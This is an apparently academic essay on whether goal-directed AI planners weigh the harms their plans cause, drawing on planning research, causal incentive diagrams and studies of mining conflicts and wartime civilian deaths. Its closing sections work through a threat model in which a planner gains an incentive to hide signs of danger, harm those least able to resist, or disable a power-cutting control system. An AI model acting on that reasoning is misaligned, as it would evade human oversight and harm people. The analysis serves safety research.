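Research on robots gives reason to doubt that planning systems have much information about their side effects. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, argue that every model of the open world is incomplete, whether handwritten or learned, and that harmful side effects come from what it leaves out. If a self-driving car's model includes travel time but not the unpleasantness of being splashed, its best plan may be to speed through puddles and soak people on the pavement. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house as it carried on cleaning. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor.

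*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes how a model can come to omit side effects. Designers usually make sure a model contains what the task requires, but they may overlook details that seem unrelated. In the paper's example, a robot has to push a box from one place to another as fast as possible. Its model includes everything that affects its speed but not what the box does to a rug, so the robot pushes the box across the rug and dirties it.

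The dirty rug is not a counterexample to line 4, because the dirt doesn't stop the box from arriving. The 2020 paper distinguishes side effects that prevent an agent from finishing its task from those that don't, and notes that the first kind is easier to identify. The gaps are therefore most likely to persist where a harm doesn't interfere with the task. This is consistent with the argument from reactions, but it is a reason to doubt that the argument covers most harms.

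Models can also leave out reactions that do matter to the task. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed not to hit obstacles stopped in front of seagulls standing in the road. They had no information that the birds would move if a car edged towards them. The cars could not get through reliably without this knowledge, as line 4 would predict. But they were already on the road before people noticed the failure and developers added the information.

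The puddles are a harder case, because people's reactions may affect the whole fleet rather than the trip being planned. A wet pedestrian can't stop the car that has just driven past, but if enough pedestrians complain, a city might restrict the fleet. A model built to plan one trip doesn't account for such a restriction, even if the company's success depends on avoiding it.

### Models learned from data

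The designers in these examples decided what to put in the model, but a model learned from data may contain a great deal that nobody chose to include. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise give two reasons why a goal is more likely to leave out something its author cares about when the model is learned. A person who builds a planning model by hand has to think about the situation it describes, and may realise that a robot crossing the room could break a vase, whereas someone who uses a learned model can set a goal without knowing what the model contains. Untrained users may also assume that the system will fill in gaps in their instructions with common sense, as another person would.

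But a learned model with a large vocabulary may be able to represent the broken vase even if the user never thought of it. A planning program could then take it into account, for example by looking for the plan that changes the fewest facts about the world. Klassen and his coauthors recommend that developers train models on more of an action's effects than those that matter for a particular goal. Otherwise, a program designed to avoid side effects will have too little information about them.

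Language models are an extreme case of this breadth. Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that they learn from text containing extensive descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, so learning to predict the next word may give them an implicit model of the world. Much of that text is about people and what they do when someone wrongs them. An agent built on such a model may be able to predict the fishers' lawsuit even if it has never planned a chemical plant, because it has learned from accounts of similar lawsuits.

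Agents of this kind probably learn to predict people's reactions more from their training data than from having to succeed reliably. They may also be able to predict rare reactions and permanent harms, for which the theorems give no guarantee, because people write about those at length. Zhu stresses that no world model has to capture every aspect of its environment, so there will still be gaps.

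## How a planner can consider a harm without ranking whole outcomes

A planner built on a language model may well be able to predict that dumping waste in a river will kill the fish and bring a lawsuit. According to line 6 of the argument, the predicted harm then influences which route the planner picks, even if the planner never ranks whole outcomes. But that depends on the planner's rule for choosing. Researchers have studied four such rules, and the same prediction can decide the choice under one and have no effect under another.

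### Four rules for choosing a route

The simplest rule is to take the first route that passes the goal test. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, reviewed 67 conference papers from the 1990s that reported planning algorithms and found that 55 treated all plans that achieve the goal as equally good. These planners usually assume that each action's effects are known exactly, so a harm counts completely or not at all. If the planner's model lists a court order as a certain result of dumping waste, route A fails the test. If the model omits the court order because it is less likely than not, route A passes, and a planner that finds route A first never considers route B.

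A planner can also take the first route whose probability of success exceeds a threshold, as BURIDAN does. The harm then matters because it lowers that probability. Without the fishers, route A would succeed with probability 0.95, so with a threshold of 0.85 the route stays acceptable until the risk of an injunction reaches about 10.5%. The dead fish don't affect the planner's choice unless the risk is higher than that, in which case it rejects the route.

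BURIDAN finds such trouble by recording why each step is in the plan. If the builders need a permit, the program links the step that obtains the permit to the step that uses it. Any action between those steps that might void the permit threatens that link. Dumping waste would be a threat if its possible effects included a court order. Kushmerick and colleagues describe two ways the program can deal with a threat without comparing one outcome with another. It can move the dangerous action to a time when it can't break the link, or it can add steps that make a harmless result of that action more likely.

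A more demanding planner takes the route most likely to reach the goal, regardless of action costs. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) call this problem MAXPROB in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*. The planner has no threshold at which a probability of success is good enough, so even a small loss of probability can change its choice.

Kolobov and his coauthors think that putting success first suits an expedition up Mount Everest, where failure can mean death, but it suits other goals badly. In another of their examples, someone has an expensive ticket to a concert in a distant city but only remembers on the day. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while an ordinary flight costs far less but might arrive too late for its connection. A planner that maximises the probability of hearing the concert hires the jet. It would likewise accept harm to other people for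 a better chance of getting there, unless those people could stop it.

The remaining rule is full outcome ranking. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) describe the aim of decision-theoretic planning as finding plans with high expected utility rather than plans guaranteed to achieve a goal. Under this rule, a harm can have a value of its own. Suppose that opening the plant on time is worth 1 and a living fishery is worth v, that route A always kills the fish and route B never does, and that the fishers have moved away, so nobody will sue. Route A then scores 0.95 and route B scores 0.90 + v. The planner chooses route B and treats the waste if v is above 0.05, a twentieth of the value of opening on time.

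| Rule | How the harm enters | Choice if the fishers may sue | Choice if they have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First route that passes the goal test | As a certain obstacle or not at all | Depends on the model and the order of search | Whichever it finds first |
| First route above 0.85 | As a lower probability, which matters only if it crosses the bar | B | Whichever it finds first |
| Most probable route | As a lower probability | B | A |
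| Highest expected utility, with v = 0.10 | As a lower probability and as a loss in itself | B | B |

Line 6 is therefore true of some planners that only search for a workable plan, provided that their model gives reactions a probability.

### Is maximising success already a ranking?

A decision theorist could object that a planner that picks the most probable route does rank whole outcomes. Give every outcome in which the plant opens on time a utility of 1, and every other outcome a utility of 0. The expected utility of a route r is then

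1 × P(G | r) + 0 × (1 − P(G | r)) = P(G | r),

so the most probable route is also the one with the highest expected utility. If so, the planner that fits line 6 best is one that ranks outcomes after all.

Haddawy and Hanks report a proof that maximising the probability of success always agrees with maximising expected utility only if utility has just two values. Suppose success is worth 1 if the fish live and 0.9 if they die, and failure is worth 0. A route that succeeds 90% of the time and always kills the fish has an expected utility of 0.81. A route that succeeds 89% of the time and spares them has an expected utility of 0.89, so it is the better choice even though it is less likely to succeed.

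A two-valued utility sorts outcomes into successes and failures, without distinguishing between outcomes within either class. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, complained that goals draw only "crude binary distinctions". They imagined a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which it gets them can differ in how long that takes, how good the bananas are, whether the monkey slips on a peel, and whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. Many outcomes with bananas are worse for the monkey than many without, but if we judged its choices only by the goal, we would find nothing wrong with them.

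Likewise, the planner treats a plant beside a dead river as equally good as a plant beside a river full of fish. The harm has weight only because it moves some probability from success to failure. For route A, the lawsuit moves 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, so the planner gives the harm to the fish exactly that much weight. This weight depends on the fishers' chances in court, so it would increase if they had a better lawyer.

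In response to the objection, line 6 is better worded as saying that a planner can take a harm into account even if it ranks outcomes *by nothing except success*. This is weaker than saying that it doesn't rank them at all, but it keeps the point that matters to the argument, that nobody has to give the harm a value. The objection also doesn't apply to a planner that stops at the first route above 0.85. Such a planner may settle for 0.86 when further search would have found 0.99, so it isn't maximising the two-valued utility. It would count as maximising something only if the calculation included the effort of searching.

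A planner could refine the two classes by using harm as a tie-breaker, but exact ties are rare, so harm would seldom affect its choice. Kolobov and his coauthors break ties by cost in the Everest case, choosing the lowest-cost plan among those most likely to succeed. Freire and Delgado (2017) proved in *GUBS* that a planner following this rule can accept an arbitrarily large increase in cost for an arbitrarily small gain in the probability of success. For example, if cost is the number of fish killed, the planner would choose a plan that kills 1,000 fish and succeeds with probability 0.90 over one that kills 1 fish and succeeds with probability 0.89.

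Freire and Delgado's alternative scores each outcome's harm within fixed limits and adds a bonus if the plan reached the goal. The size of the bonus determines how much success the planner will give up to reduce harm. If the harm scores span one point, any bonus above 89 makes the 0.90 plan win regardless of harm, while a smaller bonus can let the less harmful plan win. Setting the bonus therefore requires someone to decide how many fish the plant is worth, a judgment that isn't needed when the planner has only a goal.

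### Forbidding a harm

Designers can make a harm count for its own sake without having the planner rank outcomes. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, but one of its examples involves a less serious harm. A software agent told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

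Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent utilities, but an agent looking for the best plan may have to examine every plan. Haddawy and Hanks describe the extreme case, in which the planner's only information is which of two outcomes is better. It has to build two complete plans, work out everything that might result from each, discard the worse plan and start again, without any guidance on how to improve the one it kept. Weld and Etzioni instead built on a satisficing planner, which accepts any plan that achieves the goal and violates no constraint.

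Their "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false. In the disk example, the condition is that every file either remains on the disk or has a copy on tape. Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it checks each of the action's effects against each constraint to work out when the effect would violate it. Deleting a file would violate this constraint unless the file is already on tape.

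The planner then has four options, which Weld and Etzioni call disavow, confront, evade and refuse. It can disavow the effect if the effect was already true before the agent acted. It can confront an effect that occurs only under certain conditions by making sure those conditions don't hold. It can evade the violation by satisfying the constraint in another way, or it can refuse to use the action and look for a different one. Disavowing won't work here because the paper exists, and confronting won't work because the delete command always deletes. The agent must either copy the paper to tape before deleting it or leave it alone.

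If deleting valuable files is the only way to free enough space, the agent turns the request down. Avoiding the harm takes absolute priority over the goal, even if nobody objects to the harm. A planner with a constraint against killing fish would reject route A even after the fishers had left, and would abandon the plant if it had no way to treat the waste. The check also takes little computation. For each new action, the work grows with the number of its effects multiplied by the length of the constraints, regardless of the number of plans.

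Weld and Etzioni wanted to treat minor harms less rigidly, so they added a "restore" constraint, which requires the agent to tidy up afterwards if it can. For example, an agent that decompresses old mail files to search them should compress them again. The goal takes priority over this constraint, so the planner first finds a plan, then adds clean-up steps and drops any that prove impossible. It may therefore settle on a plan whose mess it can't clean up, even when another plan would have made no mess. They note that reconsidering the original plan could fix this, but might lead to an exhaustive search.

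Telling an agent to use as little of some resource as possible raises the same difficulty. The planner can check a fixed limit one plan at a time, but to find the plan that uses the least, it may have to look at every plan that reaches the goal.

A strict prohibition also works badly when outcomes are uncertain. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable effect, and they listed weakening these assumptions among the open problems. Even route B might kill some fish if the treatment equipment broke down. A planner that had to rule out that possibility completely would have no acceptable route left, so someone would have to specify how much risk it may accept.

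### Counting what a plan takes away from others

Klassen and colleagues, who gave the example of an oil-leaking truck that gets in the way of a beaver and a raccoon, wanted plans to do as little harm as possible. They rewrote the planning problem so that an ordinary planner, which looks for the lowest-cost plan, would count the harm as it planned.

In the rewritten problem, the plan continues after the truck reaches the factory. The planner saves a copy of the situation at that point, then deals with each goal an animal might have. For the beaver's tree, it can either find a series of moves that takes the beaver there, which adds no penalty, or mark the tree as out of reach, which adds one. It then restores the saved situation and goes on to the next goal. The complete plan with the lowest total penalty is one in which the truck leaves as many of these goals as possible within reach. Designers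 can set different penalties for different goals, for example according to how likely an animal is to have each one.

The result depends on what the planner counts. Klassen and colleagues also tried a version that penalizes every change to the world that the goal doesn't require. In the truck example, this reduced the number of changes from 17 to 13, but the animals still lost all three of their goals. The version that counted goals protected the animals better, but it took 38 seconds, compared with half a second for ordinary planning, because it had to plan for the animals as well as the truck.

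Some earlier methods protect only the agent's own future abilities. Klassen and colleagues object that a tall robot can put something on a high shelf and still reach it, but shorter robots then can't reach it. Their method would count the shorter robots' loss even if those robots had no way to retaliate. In the chemical plant example, it would penalize the planner for making fishing impossible, whether or not the fishers had a lawyer.

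The truck must still get to the factory. Its planner compares harms only among plans that succeed, whereas a "dont-disturb" constraint can rule out a plan altogether. Klassen and McIlraith's *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)* calls a side effect necessary if it occurs in every plan for the goal, and discretionary if a different plan could avoid it. If every road to the factory crosses the raccoon's path to the fountain, blocking that path is a necessary side effect, and the truck will do it to reach the factory.

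The same report points out that comparing the world before and after a plan misses harm along the way. If a person left the front door open while out buying groceries and locked it on returning, the comparison would not show that the house had stood open. Klassen and McIlraith suggest adding up the changes at every step instead.

Some harms arise only from the combined actions of several agents. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) considers agents whose models include all they need for their own tasks but omit these combined effects. A separate monitoring process detects the joint side effects and divides the penalty among the agents. As with the truck, avoiding side effects is a separate objective from the task, and the two have a fixed order of priority.

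All these methods depend on what the designers supply. An animal whose goals are not on the list gets no protection, and Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting the listed goals could disrupt unlisted ones even more. The argument based on how others might react needs no such list, but it doesn't cover anyone too powerless to interfere with the plan.

### Does a wider search give harms more weight?

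More capable planners can examine more routes, and one might expect this to make harms count for more. In one way it does. A planner that knows only route A may predict the lawsuit, but it has nothing else to choose. Once it finds route B, an injunction risk above about 7% is enough to change its choice. Suppose that it keeps looking and finds a route C, with better treatment equipment that has a 0.94 chance of being ready in time and the same 0.02 risk of an injunction. Route C succeeds with probability 0.94 × 0.98, or about 0.921, so route A now loses if its own injunction risk is above about 3%. With more good alternatives, smaller amounts of trouble can decide the matter. (Some of the alternatives may simply hide the harm better.)

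But a search through many routes is also more likely to pick ones the planner overestimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment on average, even if no single estimate is biased. The top option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate is too high.

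Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that a planner with unbiased estimates doesn't, on average, underestimate the option it chooses. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. The planner therefore overestimates its choice by at least as much as it overestimates the truly best option. Because the estimates are unbiased, its error on the truly best option averages zero, so its average error on the chosen option is zero or higher.

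The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose a planner compares 20 routes, each with a true success probability of 0.80, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 20 estimates will be on average about 1.87 standard deviations too high, so the planner will choose a route whose estimated success probability is about 0.89 (0.80 + 1.87 × 0.05). With 100 routes, the average estimate for the chosen route rises to about 0.93, and with 1,000 it rises to about 0.96.

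Requiring a route to reach 0.85 gives little protection if the planner is willing to check all 20 of these routes. None of them reaches 0.85, but each has a 16% chance of appearing to, so the planner has a 97% chance of finding at least one that seems good enough.

Failing to predict a reaction is an error of this kind, and it affects some routes more than others. Treating the waste takes time and equipment, which lowers the estimate for route B. If the model leaves out the fishers, it counts the time and equipment but not the benefit of treatment, so route A gets the higher estimate. The more routes such a planner examines, the more likely it is to find one that saves time by doing something whose danger is missing from the model.

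The curse is weaker when the planner's errors are shared across options and when the options really differ. If the planner misjudges how fast the builders work, it may misjudge every route by the same amount, which doesn't favour any of them. Leaving out the fishers mostly affects the estimates for routes that dump waste, so that error isn't shared. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. It falls to 0.54 if the options are one standard deviation apart and to 0.21 if they are two apart. The original paper gave these last two figures as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

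This is a reason to doubt that a wide search will make planners careful. A small risk of a lawsuit changes which route a planner picks only when the routes are otherwise nearly equal, and that is also when errors in the estimates most affect the choice.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull high estimates towards what is normal for options of that type, and to pull uncertain estimates more strongly. Suppose that routes like these usually succeed with probability 0.80, give or take 0.05. A familiar route with an estimate of 0.87 and a standard error of 0.02 comes down to 0.86. An unfamiliar route with an estimate of 0.89 and a standard error of 0.10 comes down to about 0.82, so the planner now prefers the familiar route.

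Ben-Haim asks where the planner would get the probabilities that this method starts from. He describes another approach, in which the planner sets a required level of success and picks the option that can tolerate the largest error while still meeting it. If the requirement is 0.80, the familiar route can tolerate an error of 3.5 times its standard error and the unfamiliar one only 0.9 times, so this approach picks the familiar route, as the first one does.

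Either approach could make a planner wary of dumping waste in a river it knows little about, but neither would reveal that people fish there. To learn that, the planner has to examine more of the possible reactions to each route, which widens the search without adding routes. In the example with 20 routes, halving the error in the estimates lowers the winner's apparent chance of success from 0.89 to 0.85, much closer to the true value. A planner with limited time has to divide it between looking for another route and examining the reactions its existing routes would provoke.

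## Which harms affect a plan's success and which do not

Predicting a reaction is worth a planner's time only if the reaction could affect its plan. In the chemical plant example, the side effects provoke a reaction that can defeat the plan (lines 2 and 3 of the argument), because the people who fish the river can go to court before the opening date. Whether the same is true of other harms depends on what connects them to the goal.

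### Drawing the connections

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision and what it affects. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which one node stands for the agent's decision, one or more stand for its utility, and the rest stand for anything else that can vary. An arrow means that one thing directly influences another, and the arrows never form a loop.

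For the plant, the decision is whether to dump the waste or treat it. Utility is 1 if the plant is running by the date and 0 if it isn't. One chain of arrows runs through the engineering:

decision → equipment ready → plant running by the date

Another runs through the river:

decision → fish die → court stops the work → plant running by the date

Suppose the waste also kills a rare mussel that nobody knows is there. The decision causes the mussel's death, but that death doesn't affect anything else, including whether the plan succeeds.

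An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can change its success by influencing that variable. Everitt and colleagues proved that in a diagram with a single decision, such an incentive is possible if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to utility. Such a path runs through the fish but not through the mussel.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the rule with a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer may have an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but putting a lecture online doesn't make anyone ill, so the lecturer has no incentive to control illness.

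The formal definition compares two quantities. For every best policy the agent could follow, there must be some other decision d for which

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

given what the agent has observed. E[U] is the expected utility of the best policy. U(X_d) is the utility the agent would get if it kept to that policy but the variable X took the value it would have had under d. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, suggest imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, the agent has the incentive. (*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) builds a definition of intention on the same diagrams.)

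In the plant example, the best decision is to treat the waste, which succeeds with probability 0.882. If the plant kept the treatment equipment but the fish died as if it had dumped its waste, the fishers would have a 0.40 chance of getting an injunction, and the plan's chance of success would fall to 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. Because the fish's survival affects the plan's chance of success, the planner has an instrumental control incentive on the fish.

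### An injunction that comes too late

Suppose instead that the court takes two years to decide and the plant has to open in one. The fishers are just as angry and just as likely to win, but a ruling would come too late to affect whether the plant opens on time, so the last arrow in the chain through the river disappears. Dumping the waste succeeds with probability 0.95 and treating it with probability 0.90, so a planner that takes the most probable route dumps it. If the fish somehow survived, the plan's chance of success would still be 0.95. The planner therefore has no incentive to influence what happens to the fish, although the harm to them is the same as before.

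Most courts fall somewhere between these extremes. Let s be the share of injunctions that would arrive before the deadline. Dumping succeeds with probability 0.95 × (1 − 0.40s) and treating with probability 0.90 × (1 − 0.02s). The two are equal when s is about 0.14, so the planner dumps the waste if more than about 86% of injunctions would arrive too late.

Designers sometimes deliberately remove the link between a harm and a plan's success. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and is rewarded when users click on them. The posts influence users' opinions, which in turn influence what they click on, so the system may learn to provoke strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict. One remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of users' original preferences, so that it gains no reward by changing their opinions.

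Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalised this remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. In one of their examples, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets a reward of 10, whereas an agent that evaluates its actions as if the person stayed put takes the long way round and gets a reward of 1.

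An agent with no incentive to influence something may still affect it as a side effect. In a simulation of content recommendation, a method for removing the incentive to influence users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw.

Under the same remedy, the planner at the plant would ignore every effect of its actions on the fishers' behaviour. It would have no reason to bribe or threaten them, but it would also have no reason to spare their fish, since it would compare 0.95 with 0.90 and dump the waste. Designers who remove an agent's incentive to manipulate people can therefore also remove its incentive to avoid harming them, which the argument relies on.

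### What a path does not settle

A path to the goal makes an incentive possible but reveals little about its strength. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't help to compare one incentive with another. Suppose dumping carries only a 0.05 risk of an injunction. It then succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.903. If the fish survived anyway, the risk would fall to 0.02 and the chance of success would rise to 0.931, so the planner has an incentive to keep the fish alive. It still dumps the waste, because treatment has only a 0.882 chance of success.

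A harm can also affect a plan's success by making it more likely, because the definition requires only that the two quantities differ. If the loss of the fish made the fishers give up and move away before anyone went to court, the harm would raise the plan's chance of success. The path in the diagram would look the same, but the planner would now have a reason to kill the fish.

The theorem also covers only one decision, but the fishers make decisions of their own. The diagram can represent their decisions by a fixed rule, such as "sue if the catch falls by half". But Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that other agents may change their rules when the situation changes. For example, fishers who learn that the company always settles may threaten to sue over smaller losses. Researchers, beginning with Koller and Milch, have extended the diagrams to several agents. *The Design and Composition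 of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes Koller and Milch's work as the first to combine this kind of causal modelling with game theory.

### Four conditions for a harm to count

The need for a plan to succeed makes an AI system take a harm into account only if someone or something reacts to the harm in time to affect the plan and strongly enough to change which route the planner accepts.

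Finally, the planner must be able to predict the reaction. The theorem describes what would help an agent that chooses optimally in the world the diagram shows, but a real planner relies on its own model of the world. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that penalties can influence an AI agent if they promote or hinder its goals and it learns of them. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) similarly argues that incentives in general have no effect unless they enter the agent's decision problem.

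A planner may still cause harm if it predicts that some people will object but not where. Suppose fishers would sue at one river in ten, and the planner can't tell which. The average risk of an injunction from dumping is then 0.04, so dumping succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912, compared with about 0.898 for treatment. The planner therefore dumps its waste in every river, including the rivers where fishers would sue and its real chance of success is 0.57.

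The table shows what a planner that takes the most probable route does when each condition fails.

| Situation | Dump the waste | Treat the waste | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions hold | 0.57 | 0.882 | Treat |
| Nobody fishes the river | 0.95 | 0.90 | Dump |
| The injunction comes after the deadline | 0.95 | 0.90 | Dump |
| Dumping carries only a 0.05 risk of an injunction | 0.903 | 0.882 | Dump |
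| One river in ten would bring a lawsuit, and the planner can't tell which | 0.912 | 0.898 | Dump |

### What conflict costs mining companies

Disputes between mining companies and local communities give some idea of how often real harms meet these conditions. For *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs*, Franks, Davis and colleagues (2014) interviewed 45 people, mostly from mining, oil and gas companies, and analysed 50 mining projects that had been through prolonged or escalated conflict with local communities. The disputes were most often about pollution and access to natural resources such as water. Protesters blockaded 25 of the projects, 15 of the 50 were suspended or abandoned, and people died in 21 of the conflicts.

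The researchers selected serious conflicts, so the rate of 15 in 50 doesn't measure the risk to an ordinary mine. The study provides better evidence of how much a reaction can cost. Several interviewees said that a mine with capital spending of $3 billion to $5 billion loses about $20 million for each week of delay. In the published accounts of a Latin American mine, a nine-month delay added $750 million to costs, which is consistent with that figure. In another case, a conflict that shut down a few power lines halted an entire operation, at a cost of $750,000 a day. Even a small reaction can therefore affect a plan's success if it disrupts something the plan can't do without.

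Conflicts that stopped projects were disproportionately common during feasibility studies and construction, when a project is smaller and easier to contest. Later, the company has invested its capital and begun to earn revenue, so both it and the government have more reason to defend the mine. Early conflict was also more likely to make a company withdraw or redesign the project, while late conflict tended to lead to compensation. At Quellaveco in Peru, where farmers feared for their water, the company agreed to draw water from elsewhere and to restore the river after mining. The redesign helped raise the project's estimated cost from $3.3 billion to $5 billion.

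Quellaveco is a good example of what the argument predicts, because people who stood to lose their water halted a plan and its owners changed it.

The study gives less reason to expect companies to predict conflict. Several interviewees insisted that its causes and costs are predictable, yet Franks and colleagues found that companies failed to count the full cost. When one company reviewed a dozen of its projects and scaled up the results, it attributed more than $6 billion in costs over two years to "nontechnical risks", which included political trouble and slow permits as well as local conflict. These were large firms with a lot of money at stake and staff whose job was to deal with communities, but those staff reported that managers tended to listen to them during a crisis and lose interest afterwards. Evidently, an organisation can have a strong reason to predict reactions and still fail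 to do it. A single AI planner might do better, since it wouldn't have to pass the warning from one department to another.

### Civilian deaths and insurgent attacks

In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro (2012) studied what happened after a graver harm, when Coalition forces or insurgents killed civilians while fighting each other in the Iraq War. They compared weekly counts of civilian deaths with weekly counts of insurgent attacks in all 104 Iraqi districts from February 2004 to February 2009.

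Troops may kill more civilians where they face more attacks, so simply comparing civilian deaths with attacks could confuse cause and effect. Condra and Shapiro relied on the fact that chance partly determines who gets hit, such as whether someone is standing where a stray round lands. In one analysis they compared changes from week to week. In another they matched district-weeks with similar recent histories of violence and examined what followed when more civilians died.

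In the matched comparison, each civilian killed by Coalition forces was followed by about 0.16 extra attacks on those forces per 100,000 residents in the next week. For the median incident, which killed two people, in an average district of about 277,000 residents, that is roughly 0.9 extra attacks. The effect faded within two to five weeks. When insurgents killed civilians, attacks on Coalition forces tended to fall, though the evidence for this was weaker in the matched comparison.

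The size of the effect is very uncertain. The week-to-week analysis gives 0.0027 extra attacks per 100,000 residents for each death. For the same incident, that is about 0.015 attacks, roughly a sixtieth of the other method's estimate. Both methods found that Coalition killings increased attacks, so the study is better evidence that civilians' reactions mattered than of how much.

Condra and Shapiro's explanation is that angry or frightened civilians stopped telling Coalition forces where the insurgents were. One or two tips could be enough for a raid that set back the insurgents in an area for weeks, so a civilian could influence the fighting without a weapon or an organisation. Condra and Shapiro had no data on tips, but Shaver and Shapiro (2016) later obtained newly declassified records for *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* and found that Coalition forces received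 less information after government forces inadvertently killed civilians.

The reaction depended on where the victims lived. In less urban districts, Coalition killings didn't increase attacks. Condra and Shapiro suggest that city dwellers see more of what insurgents do and can inform on them with less risk of discovery. They also report evidence that civilians in Afghanistan, where the war was more rural, were less willing or less able than Iraqis to punish insurgents for killing civilians. The deaths mattered equally wherever they happened, but a commander who cared only about the next few weeks of attacks would have had more reason to protect civilians in Baghdad than in a village.

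Harm can reduce resistance to a plan. Lyall (2009) compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages that it hadn't, and found that the shelled villages had 24% fewer insurgent attacks afterwards. A planner that measured success by local attacks would have concluded that shelling villages worked, even though fewer attacks did not necessarily bring Russia closer to winning the war.

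### Harms that nobody can answer

Many harms fail at least one of the four conditions, and some of them are very serious.

People can't object to a harm they don't know about. If the waste seeps into a village's wells and the villagers fall ill, they may blame an infection and never suspect the plant. Slow harms can go unnoticed for longer. Metals that build up in the riverbed for thirty years may cause no visible illness until long after the plant has opened and the plan has succeeded.

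A large harm can also have no effect on a plan's success if it is spread across many people who each lose little. Suppose the pollution costs each of 10,000 households $20, or $200,000 in all, and a lawsuit would cost $50,000. No household would gain by suing alone, even though the total harm is four times the cost of the lawsuit. If the households could sue together, the planner might have to take the harm into account.

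Other victims know what has happened to them but lack the power to stop it. Franks and colleagues observe that people in some places can't express their grievances in public, such as when an authoritarian state represses protest. The law can give victims the power to stop a project. Indigenous people in the Indian state of Orissa objected to a company's plan to mine bauxite there. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the project could go ahead only if the local village councils agreed, and all 12 rejected it. The ruling let the villagers' objections stop the mine, but it didn't change how the mine would have affected them.

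Animals can sometimes obstruct a plan, as seagulls did when they stopped self-driving cars in Boston, but they can't sue over a poisoned river. People who have not been born can't do anything. Both depend on other people to act for them, so they are protected only from harms that those people notice and are willing to fight. For example, harm to the mussel would affect the plan's success if a conservation group found the mussel in time.

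Line 2 is therefore too general, since many side effects provoke no reaction, but the mining cases support line 3 well. A planner would weigh a harm by how effectively the people affected could oppose the plan. If it had to poison one of two rivers, it would have a reason to choose the one whose users were less able to challenge it in court, even if many more people depended on that river.

### A catastrophe that leaves nobody to respond

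A larger harm usually gives people more reason to resist, but it can also destroy their ability to do so. As a simple illustration, suppose a plan kills a share x of the people who could stop it. Assume that anger is proportional to x, the capacity to act is proportional to 1 − x, and the chance of stopping the plan is 1.6 × x × (1 − x). If a tenth of these people die, the chance is about 0.14. It peaks at 0.40 when half of them die, falls back to about 0.14 when nine-tenths die, and is zero when they all die.

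The curve is invented, and a few survivors might be much more determined or capable than it assumes, but its endpoint doesn't depend on those details. If a plan kills or permanently disables everyone who could respond, nobody will respond afterwards. A planner that counted only reactions after the fact would give this worst possible outcome no weight, just as it would ignore harm to a mussel that nobody noticed.

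The remaining possibility is that people might discover beforehand what the plan would do and stop it. Suppose a catastrophic route would otherwise succeed with probability 0.95. If w is the chance that people find out in time and r is the chance that they can then stop it, the route succeeds with probability 0.95 × (1 − wr). This is lower than the chance of success of a harmless route that works with probability 0.90 if wr is above about 0.05. A one-in-four chance of discovery and a one-in-four chance of then stopping the plan would be just enough, since wr would be 0.0625. If the best harmless route had only a 0.55 chance of success, wr would have to exceed 0.42.

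Even then, the deaths themselves would not be what influenced the planner. The relevant chain is

decision → signs of danger → resistance → goal,

and the deaths lie on a separate branch with no arrow leading to the goal. A harmless plan that looked deadly would meet the same resistance, while a deadly plan that looked harmless would meet none. By the theorem, the planner could have an incentive to influence the signs but none to influence the number of deaths.

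The deaths could still affect the plan's success in two ways. First, the planner might need people. If the plant couldn't open without engineers and power station staff, the planner would have to keep them alive until it had finished, though it would need them less as machines took over their work. Second, people could set up a control system that cuts the planner's power unless a person renews its permission every hour. The system would still work after everyone had died, provided that the planner hadn't disabled it and still needed the power.

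Both kinds of protection, like resistance beforehand, influence the planner's choice only if the planner foresees the danger to its plan. If neither a recklessly misaligned system nor any person predicts that the system's plan will cause a catastrophe, nobody will resist in advance, and the catastrophe may leave nobody to resist later.

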